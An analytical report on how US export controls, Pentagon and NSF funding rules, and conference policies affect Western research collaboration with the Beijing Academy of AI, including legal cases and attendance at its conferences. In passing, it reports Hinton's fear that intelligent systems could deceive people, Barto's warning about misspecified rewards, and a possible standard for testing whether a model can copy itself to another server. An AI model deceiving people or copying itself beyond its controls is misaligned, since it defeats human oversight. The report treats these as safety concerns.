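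The new rule applies to people who export, reexport or transfer the chips, so it seems not to cover an American university that lends computing time on machines already installed in the United States. It is more likely to apply to data centers abroad, because a change in how they use their chips can count as a transfer. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which aims to stop the use of data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The public can comment on it until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

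The academy may find it no easier to borrow computing power from another Chinese institution. A January 2026 rule on licenses for some advanced chips (Federal Register, 2026) requires buyers to prevent remote use by unauthorized parties, including those prohibited under the part of the EAR that contains the Entity List. A Chinese university that bought chips on these terms would probably have to prevent the academy from using them.

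### Case 5: hosting a BAAI researcher in a US laboratory

The Entity List does not prohibit American laboratories from hosting BAAI employees, who would still need visas. These employees may attend public seminars, take courses from a university's catalog and join fundamental research without an export license. Their hosts may need a license before showing them unpublished source code or technology that falls outside those exclusions.

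BIS does not prohibit selling or giving ordinary goods to a listed organization's employee while he is in the United States. He can buy a laptop in Boston, for example, but he needs a license to take it home for the academy. A seller who knows that he plans to take it without one breaks the law by completing the sale. The deemed export rule also covers source code but excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs. A visitor could therefore use a compiled program but might need a license to read its source code.

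Model weights do not fit neatly into this distinction. They are not source code in the usual sense, but the control that BIS removed in November 2026 had classified some of them as technology, and releasing technology can be a deemed export. A laboratory can avoid the question by having visitors work on open models.

Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Considerations for Entities on BIS Entity List* describes what one host checks. The laboratory reviews short and long visits, exchange agreements and postdoctoral posts that a listed organization pays for. Its staff ask whether the visitor will have access to technology subject to the EAR or join a project that does not qualify as fundamental research. If so, the laboratory may control what the visitor can see, apply for a license or end the activity.

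A former BAAI employee is easier to host than a current one. BIS allows companies to hire former employees of a listed university after extra checks. It also does not apply the university's license requirements to students, because they do not hold the same position as staff. BAAI supports many scholars with posts elsewhere, whom the guidance does not directly address. A Tsinghua professor with a BAAI grant may not be a BAAI employee, but a host would need to check the terms of the grant.

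### Case 6: downloading BAAI's open models

Anyone may download BAAI's open models and datasets without a license. The Entity List controls what people send to the academy, and BIS has no authority over imports into the United States. Models the academy has published without restrictions are also outside the EAR because they count as published software.

Problems could arise only if a user sends something back to the academy. A developer who improves a BGE search model and posts the new version publicly counts as publishing it. If she emails a private version to the academy's engineers, she may need a license for her contribution, even though they wrote the original. She can report an error on the model's public page, where everyone can read the report.

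### Case 7: joint standards work

Section 734.10 lets researchers share some unpublished technology and software with BAAI without a license while writing or applying a technical standard. The standard must already be published, or the researchers must intend to publish it. The material must either fall under no specific control or be controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, though some cryptographic and space technology also qualifies. BIS first wrote such an exception in 2020, after Huawei's placement on the Entity List led American companies to hold back from standards meetings that Huawei attended.

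This exception could be useful for safety. The rules define a standard as a document of common guidelines or technical characteristics for repeated use, and standards work includes checking whether products conform. An agreed procedure for testing whether a model can copy itself to another server would fit that definition. American and BAAI researchers could exchange ordinary test methods while drafting it, even if they never published all of them. The exception does not cover hardware or the more tightly controlled information about advanced chips.

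The main doubt is how formal the work must be. The current text doesn't require a recognized standards body, so two institutes drafting a public standard together could plausibly qualify. They would have a weaker case if they exchanged code for months without producing a draft. Joining an established committee and keeping its minutes would be safer.

### Case 8: a British or Canadian researcher doing any of these

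A researcher in London or Toronto has more freedom than an American one, but only with material that the EAR do not cover. Whether the EAR apply depends mostly on the item, not on the sender's nationality. A British scientist may give a talk, co-write a paper or download a BAAI model on the same terms as an American. She may also send the academy unpublished code written entirely in Britain, unless one of the rules on foreign products applies. If she forwards unpublished code from a colleague in California, she is reexporting American software and generally needs a license.

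If a researcher shows code from California to a BAAI employee visiting her laboratory in London, BIS can treat this as a "deemed reexport" to China. Code that her own group wrote without American technology would usually not raise this problem.

Most foreign products going to China fall under the EAR if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of their value, although for some advanced products any amount is enough. Footnote 4 can cover even electronics with no American parts, so a Canadian university that donated a Taiwanese server to BAAI would probably need an American license.

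Footnote 4's effect on AI models trained abroad is less certain. The rule covers foreign-made "items", including software and technology as well as goods, that are products of equipment itself based on American technology. Someone could argue that a model trained in London on Nvidia chips is such a product. BIS took a similar approach in its control on model weights, treating advanced chips as part of the "plant" that produced the weights. That control is gone, and extending footnote 4 in this way would be a stretch, but a British laboratory should get advice before sending private weights to BAAI. Published weights do not raise the issue.

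British and Canadian export laws apply as well, and complying with the American rules does not satisfy them.

### Other American lists

People often confuse the Entity List with other government lists that have different effects. A Harvard guide for event organizers, *Program and Events FAQ* (2025), explains that the Treasury also freezes the assets of people and companies on its much harsher SDN list. A joint workshop that is lawful with BAAI could be illegal with an organization on the SDN list.

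The Pentagon updated its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, and since the end of that month the law has barred the Pentagon from making new contracts directly with the listed companies. It also keeps a list of foreign research institutions that it considers a risk, which officials use when they review applications for research money. The law firm Crowell & Moring advises all universities and laboratories to check their partners against this second list.

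| List | Department | Main effect | Is BAAI on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Commerce | License needed to send items subject to the EAR | Yes, since March 2025 |
| SDN list | Treasury | Frozen assets and a ban on almost all dealings with Americans | No known listing |
| Chinese military companies | Defense | Limits on Pentagon contracts | Unconfirmed |
| Foreign research institutions of concern | Defense | Closer review of Pentagon research funding | Unconfirmed |

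Officials compile the Entity List and the Pentagon's lists under different laws, so BAAI's presence on the first does not show whether it is on the others. A university planning a project should search the current editions of the Pentagon's lists for "Zhiyuan" as well as the academy's English name. Even if BAAI were on both, a joint paper would not be illegal for that reason alone, but an American co-author could lose Pentagon funding.

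### Why institutions go further than the law requires

A willful violation of the EAR can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Even without proving intent, BIS can impose a civil penalty of up to roughly $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. A university could therefore face a large penalty for emailing a file with no commercial value.

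Illegal exports by universities to organizations on the Entity List seem to be rare. Export Compliance Daily's *Trends in University Disclosures Include Possible Entity List Violations, Biohazards, BIS Says* (2024) reported that BIS had received at least nine university disclosures of possible violations of this kind in ten years. Some involved genetic material, which is very different from co-writing a paper on AI safety. The count includes only cases that universities reported themselves, so the true number of violations is probably higher, but it gives little reason to fear an ordinary academic collaboration.

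Legal review may deter more projects than the penalties do, because an administrator can avoid the work by refusing the project. Someone has to find out where each piece of code came from, whether the researchers may publish everything, and who employs the Chinese partner. A large university has an export control office for this, while a safety organization with ten employees may have to pay an outside lawyer. Berkeley Lab also reviews lectures and guest speaking, although a public talk rarely needs a license.

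Institutions also worry about how a partnership will look to politicians, donors and the press. BIS reminds prospective buyers from a listed organization that the government has found reasonable cause to link it to activities against American interests. Universities sometimes use harsher terms than those in the law. Caltech's *Foreign Universities Sanctioned by the U.S. Government* includes institutions on the Commerce Department's "Unverified List", which BIS uses for organizations whose use of American goods it could not check. A professor who sees a partner listed as "sanctioned" may reasonably conclude that he cannot work with it at all.

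The administrators who make these decisions also have little to gain from approving a project. If a joint paper with BAAI goes well, the researchers get the credit and the benefit to safety is spread across the world, but if something goes wrong, the university may have to pay a fine and explain itself to Congress. Administrators will rarely face any consequences for refusing a lawful project.

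## What has happened to joint research?

No one appears to have published a count of the papers that BAAI's staff write with Western colleagues, so it is unclear whether joint research has declined since March 2025. In 2026, however, the Pentagon stopped paying for research with organizations on the Entity List, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of American universities, announced plans to do the same.

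### Papers by BAAI and Western researchers

Before the listing, people at the academy wrote with Western colleagues about AI governance and model testing. In 2020 Zeng Yi, who headed BAAI's center for AI ethics and safety, wrote an article with University of Cambridge researchers on how countries with different cultures could cooperate on AI ethics. The paper that introduced the BGE search models, presented in 2024, also offered a set of tests for comparing such models in Chinese. Researchers at the American company Hugging Face and the University of Montreal helped write it.

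At least one joint paper has appeared since the listing. Researchers from BAAI and the Berlin company Jina AI published AIR-Bench, a test of how well search models find relevant documents, at a conference in Vienna in the summer of 2025. But they had posted a draft in December 2024, before the listing, so the paper is weak evidence of whether a Western partner would start a new project with the academy now.

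These papers are only examples, and they leave out consensus documents such as the statement on red lines. A proper count would require searching a publication database for all of BAAI's names and allowing for the delay between research and publication, since many papers from 2025 describe work that began before the listing.

Such a count would still miss some joint work, because many people at BAAI also have university posts and may list either affiliation. Huang Tiejun did not list the academy on his 2021 paper on the risks of AGI. Yang Yaodong, who has led safety research at BAAI, gave his affiliation as Peking University on a long 2023 survey of AI alignment that his group wrote with co-authors at Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon. An author worried about American rules could drop the BAAI affiliation and continue the same work, and the count would then show a fall in collaboration that had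 not happened.

### What happened after earlier listings

The closest comparison is with the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of Chinese universities with old ties to the defense industry. BIS had listed all seven by the end of 2020. *The impact of Economic Sanctions towards China-US Scientific Collaboration* (Lu and Xiao, 2025) covers 253,978 journal papers involving these universities. Papers with American co-authors became more common from 2007 to 2019, then declined sharply. Papers with co-authors from other countries, such as France and Russia, kept increasing until 2023. The pandemic should have disrupted work with France as well, so the cause of the decline was probably specific to the United States.

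It is much less clear that the Entity List caused the decline. Lu and Xiao date the first listings, of two universities in Harbin, to May 2019, but BIS did not add them until June 2020. Papers often take a year or more to write and publish, so a decline that began right after 2019 must have started for other reasons. Two more of the seven, Beihang University and Northwestern Polytechnical University, had been on the list since 2001, and their work with Americans still grew for years.

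The study has other weaknesses. Lu and Xiao give no percentage for the decline and acknowledge that they did not estimate a causal effect. One of their totals seems to imply that Americans helped write about four-fifths of the papers that the seven universities led, which is hard to believe. The seven also have much closer ties to the Chinese military than the public record shows for BAAI, so their American partners had more reason to leave.

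One rival explanation is the China Initiative, a Justice Department program against economic espionage that began in November 2018 and led to investigations of many scientists with Chinese connections. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023) used a large publication database to compare Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans to those who had not. After the program began, the average quality of the first group's papers and co-authors fell, even though export law had not changed what the researchers were allowed to do.

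American and Chinese scientists were already collaborating less when the United States listed BAAI. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analyzed 1.4 million publications and found that joint AI research between the two countries peaked in 2019, The Wire China reports. Mengye Ren, a computer scientist at New York University, told the magazine that he had seen "very few, if any" such collaborations, and that people worried about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. If BAAI has published fewer joint papers with Americans since 2025, much of the decline might have happened without the listing.

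A falling share of joint papers can also be misleading. According to *The Securitization of Science* (2026), the proportion of Chinese papers with no foreign co-author rose from 77 percent in 2018 to about 82 percent in 2025. But China's total output more than doubled, from about 604,000 papers to 1.31 million, so the number of papers with foreign co-authors also rose, from roughly 140,000 to 230,000. If BAAI's share of joint papers falls, the academy may simply be publishing more by itself, so studies of BAAI should count its joint papers as well as measure their share.

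Joint research with China developed differently in Europe than in the United States, at least until the early 2020s. *AI entanglements*, a study by the Berlin think tank MERICS, found 36,951 AI papers from 2017 to 2022 with authors in both Europe and China. Almost half had a British author. The annual number of joint papers more than doubled between 2017 and 2021, while the United States was listing a series of Chinese AI companies. The study also found that individual researchers and their groups usually start these projects, with no formal agreement between institutions. Such projects are hard for a government to see, but they also have no one to defend them if an administrator objects.

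Studies disagree about how listing affects a company's own research. Cao, De Nicola and colleagues, in *Technological Decoupling*, found that American sanctions reduced the number and quality of Chinese firms' patents, mainly because the firms worked less with American inventors. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, studied companies on China's stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022. They found that companies applied for more patents and spent more on research after BIS listed them, relative to companies it had not listed. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, which used a similar method on manufacturers, reported a 16.58 percent rise in the intensity of research spending in the year after listing, partly explained by government subsidies.

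These findings may conflict less than they seem to. A subsidy can pay for more research while the loss of foreign partners makes the research worse, and publicly traded companies are probably better placed than most to get subsidies. BAAI already depends on public money, so the Chinese government could compensate it for expensive equipment, but would have more trouble replacing a foreign colleague who has decided the partnership is too risky.

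### American funding rules

Most of the listings in these studies came before American funders began to use the Entity List to decide which research to support. In March 2026 the Pentagon (Department of War, 2026) changed its rules for research proposals. It will not fund fundamental research that a university plans to do with an organization on any of 13 government lists, or with that organization's employees. Funded projects also may not use equipment from these organizations. The Entity List is one of the 13, so the rules apply to BAAI even though they don't name it.

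The ban covers only joint work that the researchers describe in their proposal. An American professor may still use other funding to write a paper with a BAAI scientist, but the paper could complicate her next application. Pentagon officials check whether any co-author of an applicant's publications from the past five years is affiliated with a listed organization at the time of the review. If so, they require measures to reduce the risk. The University of Illinois' *Department of Defense (DoW) Updated Risk Matrix* (2026), a notice to staff, gives reporting foreign travel as an example.

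This check can cover papers written before the listing. Suppose the professor wrote a paper with a BAAI engineer in 2022, when the academy was on no American list. If he still works there when she applies in 2026, the paper counts. The Pentagon says co-authorship should not be a reason to reject a proposal. Even so, Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix*, written for the law firm's university clients, calls the rule "a real challenge", because modern papers often have many foreign authors, some of whom contribute very little.

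Listing a university affiliation on a paper does not necessarily avoid the check. The Pentagon's definition of affiliation includes part-time, visiting and honorary posts, and its officials may look for them on websites and in social media posts. A Peking University professor with a part-time role at BAAI could therefore count as a BAAI co-author. BAAI posts might not count, because the definition covers foreign governments and organizations they own or operate, and BAAI calls itself a private body. An American university would be unwise to rely on that argument.

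NSF plans something similar. In a letter of 8 July 2026, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, it told researchers that the lead scientists on its grants could no longer work with listed organizations or their employees on the funded project. Nor could they hold a post at a listed organization or take research money from it while the grant lasted. Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, described this as a move from case-by-case approval to a full ban. NSF intended to start in the fiscal year that began on 1 October, but McKenzie (2026), in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*, still called the restrictions a proposal on 4 December. She reported that NSF had dropped some of its most controversial ideas and that research groups wanted further changes.

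It is unclear whether writing a paper together counts as "collaboration" if each author has separate funding. Guancha's *美国科研新规损人不利己* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in Science, quotes Kevin Wozniak of COGR, an association that follows research policy for American universities. He said that co-authorship was not always collaboration, but that the National Institutes of Health treated it as one factor in deciding whether a grant holder had broken the rules.

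The *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, which Senator Jim Banks introduced in May 2026, would ban collaboration with organizations on the Entity List under any federal research award, expressly including co-authorship. Agencies could grant waivers, for instance for a public health purpose that researchers could not otherwise achieve. Representative John Moolenaar introduced a bill of the same name in the House. Neither bill seems to have become law. According to the American Institute of Physics, Congress had already left a broader ban out of the defense act for fiscal 2026. That measure, the SAFE Research Act, would have denied federal grants to researchers with loosely defined links to "hostile foreign entities".

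| Measure | Status | Does it reach BAAI? |
|---|---|---|
| Law against Pentagon funding for university research with institutions on the Section 1286 list | Extended by Congress for fiscal 2026 | No, BAAI is not on the July 2026 list |
| Pentagon rules on 13 lists | In force since May 2026 | Yes, through the Entity List |
| NSF ban | Still a proposal on 4 December 2026 | It would, through the Entity List |
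| Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act | Introduced in both houses in May 2026 | It would, through the Entity List |

The Section 1286 list is the Pentagon's list of foreign research institutions of concern. The University of Pittsburgh's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* reproduces the July 2026 edition. BAAI is not on the list, nor are Peking University and Tsinghua as a whole. The list does include the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences, whose name a hurried administrator could mistake for BAAI's.

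Supporters of the new rules argue that American taxpayers should not pay for research that helps the Chinese military. *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations*, from the House Select Committee on China, cites about 1,400 papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 that involved Chinese partners. More than 700 of them had partners connected to China's defense research and industry. This is good evidence of a wider problem, but it does not show whether any of the papers involved BAAI.

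Chinese critics object to NSF's use of export lists to restrict joint research. In *NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作*, a commentary in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, Hu (2026) argues that neither the Entity List nor the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies prohibits such research. Hu is right about the Entity List, since the EAR largely exempt fundamental research, though a funder may still attach its own conditions to its money. The problem is that NSF has adopted the government's judgment without reassessing each partner. The officials who listed BAAI were deciding who should receive American goods, and they applied a fairly low standard of proof. They did not need to consider whether a joint paper on AI safety would be dangerous.

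### What universities tell their staff

American universities have responded mainly by screening foreign partners. The University of Kentucky's *Forthcoming NSF Research Security Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* (2026) warned staff in August about NSF's planned ban, noting that NSF had given the university $37.3 million in fiscal 2026. The university later reminded staff to have their NSF collaborations screened. North Dakota State University went further toward legal review, telling researchers in July to have its Export Control Office check their collaborators (NDSU, 2026). Both universities acted before the NSF policy took effect.

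The University of Illinois advises its staff on papers written with a former student or visitor who has since moved to a listed organization. Authors should name the institution where that person did the work, so that the new employer does not count against them. In a separate notice on the Section 1286 list, the university urges "extreme caution" over even informal collaboration with institutions on that list.

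Some universities have ended partnerships. The Star's *As Trump flip-flops on US academia, China's brightest head back home* (2025) reports that the University of Michigan closed a two-decade partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong University in January 2025, citing national security. That was a year and a half before the Pentagon added Shanghai Jiao Tong to the Section 1286 list in July 2026. A university as cautious as Michigan would probably not start a partnership with BAAI now.

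British and Canadian universities answer mainly to their own governments. In 2022 Imperial College London decided to close two research centers sponsored by Chinese aerospace companies after the British government refused export licenses for the centers' work. Since 2024, Canada's federal research councils have refused to fund work in sensitive fields, including AI, if a researcher on the grant is affiliated with or funded by an institution on a Canadian government list. Canada compiles that list itself, so the American decision on BAAI has no automatic effect there. A team in Toronto or London without American funding can therefore work with the academy more easily than a team at Illinois, though it must still check for code and equipment subject to the EAR.

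### BAAI's open models abroad

Western developers still use BAAI's published models, which anyone may download without a license. Cloudflare, an American company that provides computing services to websites, continued to offer several of BAAI's BGE models after the listing.

The United States has therefore made it harder for the academy to get help from abroad while leaving foreigners free to benefit from the academy's work. Export controls are meant to work this way, and this arrangement spares American companies the cost of replacing software they rely on. But BGE's popularity is very weak evidence about joint research, because two groups can use each other's published models for years without ever discussing how to make them safe.

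Funding rules may eventually limit this use as well. The Pentagon bars funded projects from using a listed organization's "equipment" but does not define the word, and a cautious university might apply it to a downloaded model. The Senate bill counts access to datasets and software as a form of collaboration. That provision probably refers to sharing between partners, but a federal agency could also apply it to a file that anyone can download.

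## What has happened to conference attendance?

Well-known Western scientists have continued to speak at the BAAI Conference since the United States listed the academy. Staff of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind spoke there before the listing, but public accounts of the 2025 and 2026 conferences mention no speakers from those companies. BAAI's researchers can still submit papers to Western conferences. In March 2026, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, announced a rule against papers from sanctioned institutions but withdrew it four days later.

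### The BAAI Conference in 2023 and 2024

Western safety researchers were most prominent at the conference in June 2023. China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023) describes a particular focus on AI risks and ethics, with Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and researchers from Meta, DeepMind and Anthropic among the speakers. The program in Longport's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023) included a forum on AI safety and alignment on 10 June. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, opened the forum, Russell held a public conversation with Andrew Yao, and Hinton gave the closing talk.

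Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023) summarizes several of the talks. Altman proposed international standards for AI and hoped that Chinese and American researchers would work together on safety. Hinton feared that very intelligent systems would become good at deceiving people. He said he was nervous because he knew of no case of something much less intelligent controlling something more intelligent.

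Some of these speakers did not travel to Beijing. Altman appeared on a screen, and Synced describes the conference as a mix of virtual and in-person sessions. Many researchers behind widely used models and datasets did come to present their work, though they are little known outside the field. A list of famous speakers therefore doesn't reliably show how many foreigners attended in person.

The 2024 program seems to have had fewer famous Western speakers. The only Turing Award winner named in Synced's *AI Pioneers Gather at BAAI 2024* (2024) is Yao, who works in Beijing. The best-known foreign speaker was probably Aditya Ramesh, who led OpenAI's work on image and video generation. He discussed that technology with Saining Xie of New York University. Other speakers came from Meta, DeepMind, Stanford and Berkeley. The conference held a safety forum again, and Tegmark spoke on a panel, but Synced's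 long report mentions neither.

American open-source groups also took part. LF AI & Data (2024), the AI arm of the non-profit Linux Foundation, reported that BAAI was one of its associate members and had given it a forum of its own at the conference. A director from the foundation's Asia-Pacific office helped plan and host the forum.

### The conferences since the listing

The Zhongguancun Forum, a large technology conference in Beijing, opened two days after the listing. Joseph Sifakis, a Turing Award winner who made his career in France, spoke there at an event that BAAI hosted, according to SUSTech's *Turing Award winner Joseph Sifakis* (2025). He had presumably accepted the invitation before the listing but did not withdraw.

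The BAAI Conference followed in June. Beijing Daily's *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks* (2025) reported keynote speeches by Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton. Sutton, of the University of Alberta, is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The article does not make clear whether either man was in Beijing. Bengio's participation matters more for safety, because he had signed the statement on red lines with the academy's leaders the year before. The four themes in the article are basic theory, applications, industrial innovation and sustainable development. The article does not mention a safety forum, though one could have fallen under sustainable development.

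The clearest sign that American organizations could still work openly with the academy was an event the PyTorch Foundation held jointly with BAAI on 7 June 2025, the second day of the conference. The PyTorch Foundation is part of the Linux Foundation and looks after the software most researchers use to build AI models. The event had 16 talks, with an average audience of 160 (PyTorch, 2025). The PyTorch Foundation's executive director, Matt White, gave the first talk, and later speakers came from Intel, Hugging Face and Huawei, which is also on the Entity List. The foundation also announced that FlagGems, a BAAI project that helps models run on different makes of chip, had joined its group of recognized projects. None of this probably needed a license, since the software and the talks were public.

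However, the foundation chose BAAI as a partner before the listing. A call for speakers from PyTorch (2025) shows that it announced the event on 19 March, six days before the United States listed BAAI. Canceling would have disappointed many Chinese developers and might have looked like a political statement. Only a new joint event, planned after March 2025, would show that the listing made no difference to the foundation.

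Two Turing Award winners from abroad again spoke at the academy's conference in June 2026. Whitfield Diffie, an inventor of modern cryptography, attended in person, according to a BAAI press release carried by Barchart (2026). The release does not specify whether Andrew Barto, who developed reinforcement learning with Sutton, traveled to give his keynote. Both talks dealt with safety. HyperAI Super Neural's *From Wudao to Wujie* (2026) reports that Diffie argued for stronger confinement of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) and for mathematical methods of checking that they work as intended. Barto warned that a system can learn the wrong thing if its designers specify its reward badly. BAAI listed AI safety among the conference topics, but its release does not describe a separate forum like the one in 2023.

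| Conference | Western speakers named in the accounts | In person or by video | Safety in the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Hinton, LeCun, Sifakis, Altman, Russell, Tegmark; staff of Meta, DeepMind and Anthropic | Altman by video, the rest a mixture | Forum with Altman, Russell, Yao and Hinton |
| June 2024 | Ramesh, Xie, Tegmark; speakers from Meta, DeepMind, Stanford and Berkeley | Unclear | Forum; Tegmark spoke on a panel |
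| June 2025 | Bengio, Sutton | Unclear | No forum mentioned |
| June 2026 | Diffie, Barto | Diffie in person, Barto unclear | Listed as a topic; keynotes by Diffie and Barto |

BAAI says that more than 10,000 people attended in 2026, up from 1,500 in 2019, and that over 5 million watched online. These self-reported figures show that the event is thriving in China, but they don't include nationality, so they show little about foreign attendance. BAAI also claims that "more than 200" leading scholars took part, about the same number that the press gave for 2023 and 2024.

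The Western speakers' professional circumstances have changed more than their fame. Bengio and Sutton work in Canada, and Diffie and Barto are Americans past the usual retirement age. They probably had less to lose from a connection with the academy than an employee of an American AI company or a young professor who needs federal grants. In its 2026 release, BAAI boasts of more than 40 company founders, chief executives and chief scientists, but the industry speakers it names are all Chinese. If someone from OpenAI or DeepMind had spoken, BAAI would surely have advertised it, as it did Altman's appearance three years earlier.

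### NeurIPS and the rule of March 2026

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, or NeurIPS, meets every December, and a paper there can make a young researcher's career. The California-based foundation that runs it published the handbook for the 2026 conference on 23 March. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that, under the handbook, the foundation could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organizations. The handbook linked to a search tool from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) explained that this tool covered more restrictions than NeurIPS had to follow.

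On 25 March the China Computer Federation, China's main professional society for computer scientists, urged researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it. Caixin reported that Tu Zhaopeng of the Chinese company Tencent had declined a senior role at the conference.

On 26 March, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a much larger federation, joined in. It accused the organizers of bringing "political hegemony" into academic life (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). The same day, Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced that she would not review for NeurIPS that year. The rule did not affect her institution, but she called it absurd and unfair to researchers.

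On 27 March, CAST stopped accepting members' applications for funding to attend NeurIPS and said it would support travel to other conferences instead. NeurIPS reversed the rule soon afterwards, Baptista reported for Reuters. The organizers said they had published it by mistake after a miscommunication with their lawyers, and apologized for the alarm it had caused.

The final rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes only people and organizations on the SDN list and anyone the foundation reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with them. It expressly accepts submissions from institutions that the government labels "Non-SDN". The organizers describe OFAC as part of the State Department, but it belongs to the Treasury.

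### What the rule would have meant for BAAI

It is unclear whether the original rule would have excluded BAAI. Caixin and Tang described it as a ban on organizations on the SDN list, while Baptista wrote that it would have covered any entity under American sanctions. The confusion probably came from the search tool, which covers the SDN list and several milder Treasury lists, including one that only bars Americans from investing in certain Chinese companies. In its summary, Caixin named Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii, Hikvision and SMIC as SDNs that the rule would exclude. All five are on the investment list, so Caixin seems to have confused the two lists.

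OFAC's tool does not search the Commerce Department's Entity List. BAAI has no known Treasury listing, so a search with that tool would probably have found nothing, and the academy's papers could have gone through. But the government's combined database, the Consolidated Screening List, includes the Entity List. A conference official who checked BAAI there would have found it and could easily have concluded that it was a "sanctioned" institution.

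If the organizers had read the rule that way, nobody could have submitted a paper as a BAAI researcher. A Tsinghua professor with a part-time post at the academy might have had to leave BAAI's name off the paper or show that he did not represent it. This would have applied to safety papers too, since the rule made no exceptions by subject.

The organizers made a legal error in treating all sanctions as bans on services, whichever list they had in mind. Of the lists in question, only the SDN list bans services. The investment list concerns shares, and the Entity List does not stop a conference from reviewing a paper that its authors intend to publish. Sending the reviewers' comments to BAAI's authors would rarely be a problem either.

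NeurIPS may still be applying the SDN list more strictly than it has to. In 2004, according to The Transmitter, OFAC reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from countries under US embargoes. Journals of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a US professional society, could then go on reviewing and editing work from Iran and Cuba. That decision was about countries, so it does not settle what a conference may do for an organization on the SDN list. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told the magazine that NeurIPS could have disclosed whether it had asked OFAC for an exemption.

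Tan welcomed the reversal but disliked a world in which the United States could control academic publishing by itself. It is unclear whether CAST restored its travel money. NeurIPS (2026) scheduled the main conference for Sydney from 6 to 12 December, with smaller gatherings in Atlanta and Paris from 9 December, so there are no attendance figures yet. Total submissions will be a poor measure of a Chinese boycott, because they more than doubled between 2020 and 2025, to over 21,500. A count of accepted papers by institution would be more useful and could show whether BAAI's researchers stayed away.

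### The IEEE and Huawei in 2019

The IEEE had made a similar mistake with the Entity List itself. In May 2019, two weeks after the United States listed Huawei, the society told its journal editors that Huawei employees could no longer review or edit papers, though they could still submit their own work and attend conferences. The IEEE was worried because reviewers see unpublished manuscripts, which might contain technical information that needed a license.

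Chinese scientists protested at once. Zhang Haixia, a professor at Peking University, resigned from two IEEE editorial boards, and the China Computer Federation suspended its cooperation with one of the IEEE's branches. The IEEE asked the Commerce Department what the rules required and, after the department replied, lifted the restriction within days of announcing it.

The IEEE case is the better legal precedent for BAAI because it arose from the Entity List. It also shows how a misreading of the rules could harm the academy. BAAI leads an IEEE working group on standards for testing large models, according to Synced, and such a group needs its members to be free to comment on each other's drafts.

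In both disputes the organizers retreated within a week, because they needed Chinese authors and reviewers and the disputes were visible to the whole field. BAAI cannot count on the same pressure if a small workshop quietly drops a BAAI speaker. There would be no public rule to withdraw, and the speaker might never learn the reason.

### Visas, travel limits and employers

At the end of February 2025, more than three weeks before the listing, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. The officials feared that travelers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. People could still go, but they had to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards. The report did not single out BAAI, but its senior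 staff would be natural targets for such advice because they build large models at an institute that the city government supports.

American visas are another, older obstacle. Since 2020 the United States has refused student and exchange visas to many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions it believes support the military. This policy does not cover the business visas that people normally use for short conferences, but a consular officer can still delay or refuse an application. The Entity List does not bar BAAI's employees from entering the country, though an officer who finds their employer on it may well ask more questions.

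Conference organizers have begun to plan around visas. NeurIPS added a site in Mexico City to its 2025 meeting in San Diego, partly because some researchers had struggled to enter the host country in earlier years. The 2026 sites in Sydney and Paris should also make it easier for BAAI researchers to attend, although Australia and France have their own security checks. Roudi, who was born in Iran, has never attended NeurIPS, partly because getting an American visa takes so much time. He would be happy to see conferences leave the United States.

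BAAI's staff have found it easier to take part in some meetings elsewhere. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Juntao DAI* (2025) names a researcher from the academy's center for the safety of language models as a contributor to the conference's April 2025 meeting on safety research, held a month after the listing.

Many Western companies and universities forbid staff to take their usual laptops to China, and some require approval for the trip. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to keep its distance. It tightened its block on Chinese users in July 2024, a month after Ramesh spoke at the academy's conference, and has since competed with Chinese developers much more directly. An OpenAI manager could have turned down an invitation from BAAI in 2025 for reasons unrelated to the Entity List.

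The listing may therefore be only one of several reasons American companies disappeared from the program, and perhaps a minor one. It could have mattered more in borderline cases, for example by giving a company lawyer a simple reason to reject a trip that used to be routine. One could separate its effect from that of the general rivalry by comparing attendance at BAAI's conference with attendance at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which faces the same rivalry but has no listed host. If OpenAI and DeepMind staff kept going to Shanghai after March 2025 but stopped going to Beijing, the listing would be a likely cause.

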